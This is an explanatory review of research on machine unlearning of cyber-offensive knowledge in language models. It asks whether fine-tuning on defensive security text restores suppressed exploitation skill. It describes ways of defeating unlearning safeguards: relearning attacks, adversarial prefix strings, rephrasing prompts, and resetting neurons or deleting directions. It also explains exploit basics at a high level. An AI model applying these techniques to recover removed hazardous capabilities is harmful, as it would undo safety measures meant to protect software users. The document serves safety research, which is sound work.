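# Whether fine-tuning on defensive security material restores unlearned offensive capability

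## Background: unlearning, fine-tuning and security skills

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer trains it on large amounts of writing and computer code, and the training sets billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what the model can do. The training data includes a great deal about computer security, so a capable model can attack software as well as write and repair it. Many developers would like to remove the ability to attack software without losing the ability to write and repair it, and some have begun to release models with deliberately reduced cyber ability. One way to attempt this is machine unlearning, in which the developer changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest.

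Unlearned knowledge often comes back, though. Companies routinely adapt finished models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a comparatively small dataset, and this can restore what unlearning removed. Researchers call this relearning, or benign relearning when the fine-tuning data does not contain the forgotten content.

Defensive security material describes the same flaws that attackers exploit, so fine-tuning an unlearned model on it might restore the model's ability to attack. A company could cause this unintentionally by training the model on repair records, vulnerability notices and secure-coding guides to make a better defensive assistant. If a modest amount of defensive text restores the ability, the unlearning probably only suppressed it, meaning that the model stopped showing the ability but its weights still held most of what produces it. If the unlearning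 had removed the ability from the weights, the model would have to learn it afresh.

### One flaw and the texts about it

Suppose a program receives messages over a network. Each message starts with its length, and the program copies that many characters into a space in memory with room for 100. The programmer forgot to check that the length is 100 or less. This missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make the program do something its programmer never intended. Anyone who sends 500 characters overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and the program will probably crash.

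A proof of concept is an input that demonstrates the flaw, usually by causing that crash. In an exploit, the attacker chooses the overflowing characters to control what the program does, which in the worst case means running the attacker's own code. Getting from the crash to that outcome takes several steps because modern systems have defenses. For instance, they place data at random addresses, so the attacker must first find the addresses they need. Exploitation skill is the ability to carry out all these steps and turn a software flaw into a working attack.

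The repair, called a patch, is one added line that rejects overlong messages. A patch diff lists the lines that a patch removed and added. The vendor then publishes an advisory, a notice that identifies the affected versions, the type of flaw and how serious it is. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CyberGym* that such notices often come without a working proof of concept. They cite an older estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. A secure-coding guide gives the general rule, which here is to compare the length with the available space before copying. In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers plant a flaw like this in a small program to protect a secret string, the flag. Players score points by exploiting the flaw to read the flag, and they often publish write-ups of how they did it.

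All of these count as defensive material, meaning text or code written to prevent, find, explain or fix vulnerabilities, but they differ in how much of an attack they reveal. The guide mentions no particular flaw. The diff shows the line where a check was missing, and Wang and colleagues describe how attackers routinely work backwards from a vendor's patch to the flaw, then target machines that haven't been updated. The contest write-up contains an entire attack, from the flaw to the flag, so its content is offensive even though defenders learn from such write-ups.

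### Testing knowledge and testing skill

The easiest way to test a model's cyber ability is to ask it questions. WMDP-cyber is the computer-security part of a benchmark (a standard test set) that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues split a cyberattack into four stages: reconnaissance of the target, weaponisation (finding a flaw and building an exploit for it), exploitation, and post-exploitation, in which the attacker keeps control of the machine. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions for each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Weaponisation accounts for 1,242 questions, most of which involve reading program code or captured network traffic. The questions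 cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. They favour knowledge that is mainly useful to attackers, so that unlearning it would harm defenders less.

A WMDP-cyber score is weak evidence of a model's ability to carry out exploitation. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps. Zephyr-7B, the small model on which they ran most comparisons, scored 44.0% before any unlearning, and GPT-4 scored 55.3%. These scores are only about 20 to 30 points above guessing, which limits how much unlearning could remove or fine-tuning could restore. For biology, they compared the public questions with 122 withheld ones on especially sensitive matters and found similar scores on both, before and after unlearning. They describe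 no such check for cybersecurity.

Other benchmarks run the model as an agent, connected to tools that let it execute commands and read the results. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 professional-level tasks from four capture-the-flag contests. In one task, the program's own files leak a login, and a careless comparison in the code lets a visitor skip the one-time password; the agent has to notice both and combine them to reach the flag. Difficulty is measured by the time the first human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The models of 2024 solved nothing unaided that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. Evaluators still use the set; *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a version with 39 challenges and up to three submissions for each. Each task is self-contained and typically calls on one skill, so solving it is good evidence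 of that skill but weaker evidence that a model could attack a large, hardened product.

CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 past flaws from 188 real software projects. The agent receives a text description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. In an easier setting, it also receives the patch diff. The benchmark therefore measures the ability to turn an advisory or a diff into a proof of concept, and tests nothing beyond the crash. The best combinations of model and tools succeeded on about 20% of tasks in 2025. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the whole cycle of finding, triggering and patching a flaw, with 920 flaws from 139 projects.

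ExploitBench starts roughly where CyberGym ends. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gave the agent a short description and the patch diff for each. They award up to 16 separate marks along a ladder:

- reaching the repaired lines of code;
- triggering the flaw;
- gaining controlled reads and writes inside the protected area where V8 confines a page's data;
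- getting out of that area into the rest of the program's memory;
- taking over the program and running arbitrary code.

The bottom rung of ExploitBench matters most for this topic. Lee and Brumley call it mostly a patch-reading exercise and treat it as a floor rather than a result. In May 2026, the eight public models they tested routinely reached the flawed code and triggered crashes, but only one ran its own code, on a single flaw and with its vendor's own tooling. An unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. By the summer, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that test AI models, reported an average of 20 of 41 for the most capable models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 managed none, although its overall ExploitBench score was 32%. A model can evidently climb a good part of the ladder without completing an attack, so an experimenter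 who sees a score rise after fine-tuning needs to know which rungs it rose on. *ExploitGym* (2026), a separate test despite the similar name, covers ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and records only success or failure.

### How developers unlearn

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) gives the standard formulation of unlearning, which divides the training data into a forget set, whose effect the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as before. Ideally, the model would then behave as though it had only ever trained on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this but is too expensive, so developers look for cheaper methods. The forget set is hard to define for exploitation skill because nobody has a list of the documents that taught it, so developers assemble material that represents the skill and hope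 the effect generalises. The clean comparison for an unlearned model is with a never-exposed reference model, a comparable model trained from the start without the offensive material.

The oldest family of unlearning methods raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on the material to be forgotten (the forget set). Gradient ascent does this by reversing the sign of the ordinary training update. Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed that this tends to wreck the model because the updates stay just as strong on passages it can no longer predict, so its outputs keep drifting until they become gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the updates as forgetting proceeds. It in effect multiplies the gradient-ascent update by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the probability the current model assigns to a forget-set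 passage divided by the probability the original model assigned to it, and the developer chooses β. At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the factor falls to about 0.18 when the passage is ten times less likely and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. On a test with biographies of 200 invented authors, NPO could forget half of the material, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

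Both objectives concern only the model's output probabilities, not what its weights store. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent starts a new course of training that leaves the underlying representations largely intact, rather than reversing the original training.

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, scrambles those representations directly. Each layer of a model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. RMU picks one layer and adjusts the weights so that activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed random direction at a large magnitude, which leaves later layers little usable information. A second term keeps activations on retain-set text close to their original values. For the cyber forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, with terms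 such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "binary exploitation", then had a language model keep only passages with detailed offensive procedure. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP-cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell by only one point, to 57.1%. Its score on MMLU's computer-security questions fell from 65% to 45%, so the model also lost a good deal of introductory security knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it, because it alters the weights in only three layers.

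Li and colleagues collected a retain set from neighbouring subjects such as operating systems and systems programming, but then used Wikipedia text instead. They explain that RMU worked better when the retained text differed in kind from the forgotten text, because the model did not relearn what it had just lost. This is a passing remark rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that related material can restore unlearned knowledge even during unlearning.

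A third family of methods trains against simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes one called TAR. It first scrambles the forget-set representations, much as RMU does, and then repeats a loop 750 times. Each pass fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how far it has recovered on held-out forget text, and changes the starting weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. TAR minimises λ₁ · E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ), where θ is the weights, E is the average over simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

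Tamirisa and colleagues ran 24 real fine-tuning attacks in the cyber domain, most of them on the forget set, against a model that scored 46.4% on WMDP-cyber without any safeguard. On average, the attacks raised the score from 29.5% to 42.2% with RMU, and from 23.6% to 28.6% with TAR. TAR also lowered general ability, measured on the rest of MMLU, from 68.2% to 60.7%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later tested TAR and one other safeguard and found them vulnerable to simple attacks.

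The cyber forget set in these experiments consisted of about 18,000 capture-the-flag write-ups. A security team would consider the same documents training material, but fine-tuning a TAR model on them would retrain it on the forgotten text, so any recovery would not be benign relearning. Patch diffs, advisories and coding guides avoid this problem because they appear neither in that forget set nor among the search terms that Li and colleagues used.

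Data filtering avoids unlearning by leaving chosen material out of training from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. A filtered model is also the closest practical approximation to a reference model that was never trained on the material. However, the developer must decide what to exclude before training, and the same page often serves both attack and defence. Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also put the missing information back.

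### Fine-tuning and who does it

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. It replaces a layer's weight table W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 16, the rank Tamirisa and colleagues used, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Low-rank fine-tuning is therefore cheap enough for small companies. It is also a separate attack to defend against. TAR, which simulated only full fine-tuning attacks during training, varied in its resistance to low-rank attacks.

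Defensive fine-tuning happens in at least three settings. In one, an attacker has downloaded a published model's weights and can train it on anything, unmonitored. This attacker hardly needs defensive material. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to a small model and then fine-tuned it on the cyber forget set, its WMDP-cyber performance recovered. Defensive text would matter here mainly as a substitute for such data that is easy to obtain and arouses no suspicion.

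In another case, a customer uploads data to a hosted fine-tuning service, and the company trains and serves the model without releasing the weights. The company can screen the data, but a file of security advisories gives it no reason to object, whatever the customer intends. Li and colleagues suggest that such a company can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before it serves the model. For a security customer, this might remove much of the knowledge the customer paid to add, since RMU lowered scores on the computer-security part of MMLU.

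In the remaining setting, a security team fine-tunes an open model to sort incoming vulnerability reports or review patches, without meaning to restore offensive skills. If exploitation skill returns, the team may never find out, because it tests the model only on sorting and reviewing. It may then give the model to colleagues or publish it, and users may trust it because the original release had safeguards. TAR adds a different hazard. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that well-meaning users whose data contains forget-set material may end up with a model that performs poorly at everything.

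### The question as a chain of premises

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on ordinary defensive material after its exploitation skill was unlearned, and then tested whether it could exploit anything. The argument that the skill would return depends on four premises, all of which must be true.

1. Unlearning mostly suppresses. Shankar and colleagues find that no family of methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. That is a weaker claim than the premise needs, since a method can fall short of perfect removal and still destroy most of a skill. Specific tests can tell suppression from removal.

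2. Harmless training undoes suppression. Most of the recoveries described so far came from fine-tuning on the forgotten material itself, so they do not establish this. There is also a result on the other side: Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model with unlearned biology knowledge on economics text, and its score on the biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

3. Defensive material is close enough to do so. If any text at all revives suppressed skills, this premise holds trivially and there is nothing special about defensive text. If closeness matters, patch diffs are better candidates than coding guides. Material that comes too close, such as contest write-ups, may simply teach the skill again.

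4. What holds for facts holds for skills. Most relearning experiments count correct answers to questions. Exploitation requires many dependent steps, and the public models that Lee and Brumley tested could reach and trigger a flaw far more often than they could build anything on it. A fine-tuned model might recover every fact that WMDP-cyber asks about and still stall at the crash.

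## Suppression and removal

Suppression leaves most of what produces an ability in the model's weights and removal does not, so either word makes a claim about the weights, whatever the model happens to output. Nobody can yet read a model's abilities straight off its weights, so researchers infer one state or the other from experiments. They have called knowledge "removed" on the strength of at least four different findings:

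1. The model fails a test of the knowledge.
2. The model behaves like a never-exposed reference model.
3. The weights carry no usable information about the forgotten content.
4. Getting the knowledge back takes as much training as a never-exposed model would need to learn it.

These findings can disagree, and much of the dispute over whether unlearning works arises because some researchers check test scores while others check the weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) also distinguishes three goals of unlearning. Exact unlearning seeks a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set, approximate unlearning seeks to limit the statistical influence of the forgotten data, and heuristic unlearning seeks only a model that won't produce the forgotten content. Most work on hazardous knowledge is heuristic, so a developer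 can truthfully report success while the knowledge remains in the weights.

Shankar and colleagues rank the possible outcomes of unlearning from behavioural suppression, through weakened internal representations, to true forgetting. They argue that the threat determines which level a developer must reach. Stopping a model from reciting copyrighted text may be enough, but they set true forgetting as the minimum for hazardous knowledge, including attack techniques.

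### Low scores on WMDP-cyber

Evaluators usually score WMDP-cyber by showing the model a question with four lettered answers and taking the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. They can also drop the letters and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer, adjusted for length. If unlearning had deleted the knowledge, the model should score poorly with both methods.

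In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic tested publicly released checkpoints (saved versions of models) that had already gone through cyber unlearning. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When scored on the letter they chose in multiple-choice questions, some checkpoints got close to 25%, about the same as guessing. When scored on the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

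Shone and Dunlap then examined the models' neurons. A neuron is a small unit that, when active, adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the model's running representation of the text. One tested model has about 460,000 of them. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after unlearning and found two ways of hiding knowledge.

In one form of suppression, security text triggers a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a hidden reaction that a particular input sets off. RMU is designed to do something similar, since it pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. The checkpoints with the most impressive letter scores were of this type.

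The other way works near the output. With gradient ascent, NPO, a simplified version of NPO called SimNPO, and TAR, the answer appears to form about halfway through the model's layers, and the last layers suppress it. Unlearning raised the activation of a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text by 3 to 50 times, or hundreds of times under TAR. TAR held up well when Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it with fine-tuning, but its resistance may come more from strong suppression than from missing knowledge.

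Two interventions suggest that the knowledge survived. In several of the unlearned models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's internal signal on security questions in one common direction. These models ranked the right answer first on only 32–47% of questions, but the share rose to 72–84% when Shone and Dunlap deleted that direction.

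Resetting so few neurons to their original state seems unlikely to bring back the answers by itself. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to 凤凰网, it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. Deleting a direction is cleaner evidence because it only removes something from the model. However, both interventions concern the ability to recognise a right answer, which is quite different from exploitation skill.

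The two mechanisms also lead to different predictions about defensive fine-tuning, though these are inferred, not tested. Training on patch diffs and advisories rewards a model for predicting security text. A trigger that scrambles the model's handling of security text interferes with that prediction, so the training should tend to remove it. A block near the output, built from neurons that act on all text, might weaken under almost any fine-tuning data, and harmless data does often restore answers. If so, defensive material would have no special role in restoring them.

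Full-text scoring has its own problems. Feng and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern in biology. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy when scored by letter, but full-text scores did not recover in the same way, least of all for models unlearned with NPO. They also took Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning and searched for the shortest added string that would make each version answer a question correctly. Three ways of defining a correct answer gave three different verdicts:

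- When the right letter only had to beat the other three letters, RMU and NPO both made the search slightly less successful.
- When the right letter had to beat every other entry in the model's vocabulary, both made it much less successful.
- When the model had to write the answer out, RMU made the search less successful, and NPO tended to make it more successful than before unlearning.

Other work is also divided. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* warns that multiple-choice scores may obscure how an unlearned model behaves in free-form writing. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) concludes from raw output scores that the answer format generally doesn't conceal knowledge the unlearned models retain, though RMU models' performance varies greatly by format. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the result for 14 of 23 checkpoints. A low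 score in one format is evidence about that format, so a claim of removal needs evidence from several.

### Matching a model that never saw the material

A stricter standard compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested this standard in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Microsoft Research publicised the experiment in November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The experiment fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then made it unlearn some of the authors. The main score, Forget Quality, measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model trained only on the retained authors, with higher scores meaning a closer match. With two authors to forget, SimNPO scored 0.999 and NPO scored 0.919.

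Next, a second language model rewrote the 40 questions about those two authors in eight styles, such as role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical questions and sentences to complete. A third model, fine-tuned on the biographies, scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.2 counted as successful attacks. The second model reworded its failed attempts and tried again. Before unlearning, 87.5% of attacks succeeded. Afterwards the rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO and 84.3% for RMU. So a model can match the reference on one statistic and still reveal most of the information it was meant to forget.

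Some of the apparent leaks may be guesses. In one example, the unlearned model is asked where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and answers Kuwait City, Kuwait. A model with no information about him would probably give the same answer, since "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti". Retries make a correct guess more likely, because the judge has the correct answer and the attacking model keeps trying until the judge accepts a reply. A human annotator who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the other three were plausible but wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks.

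There is independent evidence that models can partly guess the answers in this dataset. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before the invented authors existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. The recovery rates that Gupta and colleagues report therefore need to be compared with the results of the same attacks on a model trained only on the retained authors. Without this control, the gap between 72.8% and 87.5% can't show how much the unlearning deleted. Plain questions translated into seven other languages recovered far less information from the models. By a different measure, word overlap, only 33 of 1,116 replies leaked.

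Prompts can also carry answers into a model. In an earlier attack, Łucki and colleagues found a string of 100 tokens (word fragments) that, placed before any question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on the biology part of WMDP. Feng and colleagues calculated that specifying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits. The string could therefore contain the answers, though this doesn't prove that it does.

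To test whether a string could transfer knowledge, researchers trained a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a string on that model using only seven questions. Adding the string before the questions raised the accuracy of a copy that had not memorised them from 39.9% to 53.8%. With the string, accuracy was 53.9% when scored by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answers, so some of the apparent recovery may have come from the model getting better at picking letters.

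### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) has the cleanest design so far. It defines removal in a way that doesn't depend on any particular test. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the unlearned weights should not differ predictably from those in a world where it was founded in 1949. Formally, removal means I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure, and I mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

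Their test approximates this quantity. They collect facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some gives no help with the rest, and split them at random into a training part T and a validation part V. The unlearning method has to make the model forget both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. A good unlearning method is one that keeps this accuracy low against the best attack:

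U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

Ordinary relearning tests fine-tune the model on the forgotten material, so they may teach it again. Here the attacker trains the model only on T, which contains nothing from V and no hints about it. If the model can then answer questions in V, the answers must have already been in its weights. Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold or garble such facts, and the effect carries over to V because the unlearning treated T and V alike.

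They used four sets of facts:

- Years contains major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU is the broad academic exam, regrouped into ten categories with little overlap. Four served as T, one as V, and the other five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 questions from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, after aggressive filtering of questions that shared information.
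- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model had to learn these first, through fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU; gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set; and training the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Each split had 157 questions, with 628 for training and 157 for testing. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the model could not pass or fail on format alone.

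On the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, retraining on T recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on V, whichever unlearning method had been used. This recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining, so any benefit from practising multiple-choice questions cancels out. The rate also gives credit for guessing. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but measured from the 25% that guessing yields, the unlearned model would have regained 81% of the original's lead over guessing. A model that knew nothing would still get a recovery rate of 36% in this example, which is why other formulas subtract the guessing score. Most of the knowledge survives under either calculation.

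Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the Years questions, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%, and retraining on T still recovered most of the forgotten dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and in a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Recovering it in the RepNoise model required a wider search of training settings.

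There is evidence that a test like this can indicate removal as well as suppression. On the random birthdays, recovery was under 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. A recovery rate under 35% is therefore about what one would expect from real removal if the original model knew nearly all the dates.

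For the opposite check, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on the others quickly raised it to 83%.

Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to reverse than knowledge from the original training. If so, experiments on newly taught biographies of invented authors make unlearning look more effective than it would be on a model's security knowledge, which built up over its whole training.

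A high score on V shows that the unlearning hid the facts, but a low score is less conclusive. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not restore the facts in V, and they would look deleted. For exploitation, the more serious limitation is that the design doesn't work for skills, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. It requires items that share no information, but practice on one programming problem helps with the next. They therefore dropped WMDP's skill-based questions, including ones that ask which inputs make a piece of code return a given value. Those questions are among the closest in WMDP to exploitation. So the best evidence that unlearning hides security knowledge comes from a question set with most of the skill-based questions removed.

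They also doubt that safety always requires removal, since making information hard to reach may be enough. Shankar and colleagues set a stricter standard, and the disagreement is mostly about who has the weights. A company that serves a model without releasing its weights or offering fine-tuning could in principle rely on suppression that resists prompting, but a company that publishes the weights can't.

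### What recovery costs

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore an ability does not by itself show whether unlearning suppressed or removed it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies for the claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger note that if an ability returns after 100 steps, it is impossible to tell whether it was hidden or removed without a reliable baseline for comparison. Methods that slow down fine-tuning, such as RepNoise, make step counts even harder to interpret because they increase the training needed for recovery while leaving the knowledge in place.

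The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a capability can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may need very little to learn a skill it never had. Suppose a developer keeps every exploit, attack tutorial and contest write-up out of a model's training data. The model still becomes an excellent programmer and can explain how a program lays out its memory and what happens when a copied message overruns its buffer. Someone then fine-tunes it on five worked exploits, and it starts writing new ones.

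Before it sees the five examples, this model fails tests of exploitation, or at least does poorly on them. It also matches the never-exposed reference model perfectly, because it is one. The skill is therefore absent by both standards. Five examples are enough to produce the skill, but a model that programs this well needs only five to learn it for the first time. Comparing the number of examples with the reference therefore also shows that the skill was absent, although a developer who looked only at the five examples would conclude that it had been there all along.

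The information standard fits offensive security knowledge poorly. The consequences of an overlong message follow from how computers work, whereas a birth year could have been different with everything else in the world unchanged. Anyone who understands memory well enough can work out a good deal about attacking it, so a model that keeps that understanding necessarily carries information about exploitation. Deeb and Roger did not intend their condition, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, for such cases, and a developer could only approach it here by damaging the model's programming ability.

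The same thing happens on a small scale with facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes models that had apparently lost a fact but could still infer it from related knowledge, including knowledge they held with low confidence. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its account of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dangerous abilities. The company says some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

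The model in this example is best described as lacking the skill but still unsafe. Removal describes what the weights hold compared with a model that never saw the material, not how close the model is to acquiring the skill. There is a formal proof that independence from the filtered data does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning.

If an unlearned model starts writing exploits after training on a thousand patch diffs, the skill may have been only suppressed, or patch diffs may be enough to teach it to any model that codes well. Fine-tuning a reference model that was never exposed to offensive material on the same diffs would help distinguish these explanations. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker who has the finished model, but it matters to the developer because better unlearning might fix suppression. If any model that codes well can learn the skill from patches, it could relearn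 the skill even after perfect deletion, unless the developer also gave up some of its coding ability.

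## Recovery after harmless fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger recovered forgotten facts by training the model on other facts from the same forget set. Other researchers have trained on material less related to the forgotten content, including encyclopedia-style background, questions about unrelated subjects, and even filler text.

### Background reading

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, set out the basic procedure. They unlearn a forget set, fine-tune the unlearned model on a small amount of related text that does not contain the answers, and then ask the model about the forgotten material. They assume an attacker who has only the unlearned weights or access to a hosted fine-tuning service, without the original model or the whole forget set.

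In one test, Hu and colleagues used ten of the invented authors common in unlearning research. A small model, Phi-1.5, learned about the authors and then unlearned them by gradient ascent. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the author's other books. The attack succeeded 40% of the time after 30 fine-tuning steps. An ordinary Phi-1.5 that had never seen the authors scored 0% after the same training, so the titles must have come from the unlearned weights. After 60 steps the success rate had fallen to 20%, and in one case the model had begun to invent titles that imitated the one in its fine-tuning data.

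The test on hazardous knowledge is closer to the security question. Hu and colleagues used each of five methods to unlearn the WMDP forget sets for biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write at least 800 words of general background on the things each question mentions, or at least 12,000 words in total. They also had GPT-4 cut any passage that gave away the answer. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on this text for one or two passes, depending on the method.

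The test used 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and GPT-4 graded the models' written answers from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 and Llama-3-8B averaged 3.69.

| Unlearning method | Zephyr-7B, unlearned | Zephyr-7B, after background text | Llama-3-8B, unlearned | Llama-3-8B, after background text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
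| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| KL minimisation (gradient ascent that also holds outputs on the retain set steady) | 2.19 | 6.14 | 2.61 | 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |
| SCRUB (pushes outputs away from the original model's on the forget set, and keeps them close on the retain set) | 1.06 | 5.87 | 1.06 | 3.43 |

Thirty of the test's 70 questions came from WMDP-cyber and 40 from biology. Hu and colleagues report a single average, so readers can't tell from these figures how well the cyber answers recovered.

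The paper's one printed cyber example is a question about how someone could compromise a smart-home system. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B listed common types of attack and ways to prevent them, and scored 7. After unlearning, it repeated a meaningless fragment and scored 1. After fine-tuning on the background text, it wrote a general essay on the security risks of smart homes and scored 9. Neither the answer that scored 7 nor the one that scored 9 describes a working attack. GPT-4 graded how well each answer addressed the question, and a fluent essay does well by that standard.

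Several relearned models in the table also beat the original, so they gained something besides the forgotten knowledge, perhaps a habit of answering at length. The unlearned models had been producing gibberish, and some of the rise in scores may just be the return of readable English. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that relearning partly repaired a collapsed Zephyr-7B instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. Hu and colleagues ran the never-exposed control for the invented authors and two other datasets, but not for WMDP, for which no never-exposed Zephyr-7B exists.

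RMU held up better, at least on written answers. The background text raised the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%, but its written-answer score rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, because the model mostly repeated a single token. When Hu and colleagues first zeroed the layer that RMU had scrambled and then fine-tuned the model, the written score reached 4.84, though multiple-choice accuracy was lower, at 40.3%. Most of what the model needed to write the answers was evidently outside the scrambled layer. Resetting the layer requires knowing which one RMU scrambled.

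Recovery depended heavily on the choice of harmless text. On a multiple-choice version of the WMDP test, gradient ascent had cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on English background text raised it to 47.8%, and on German background text to 43.8%. Gibberish left it at 25.1%.

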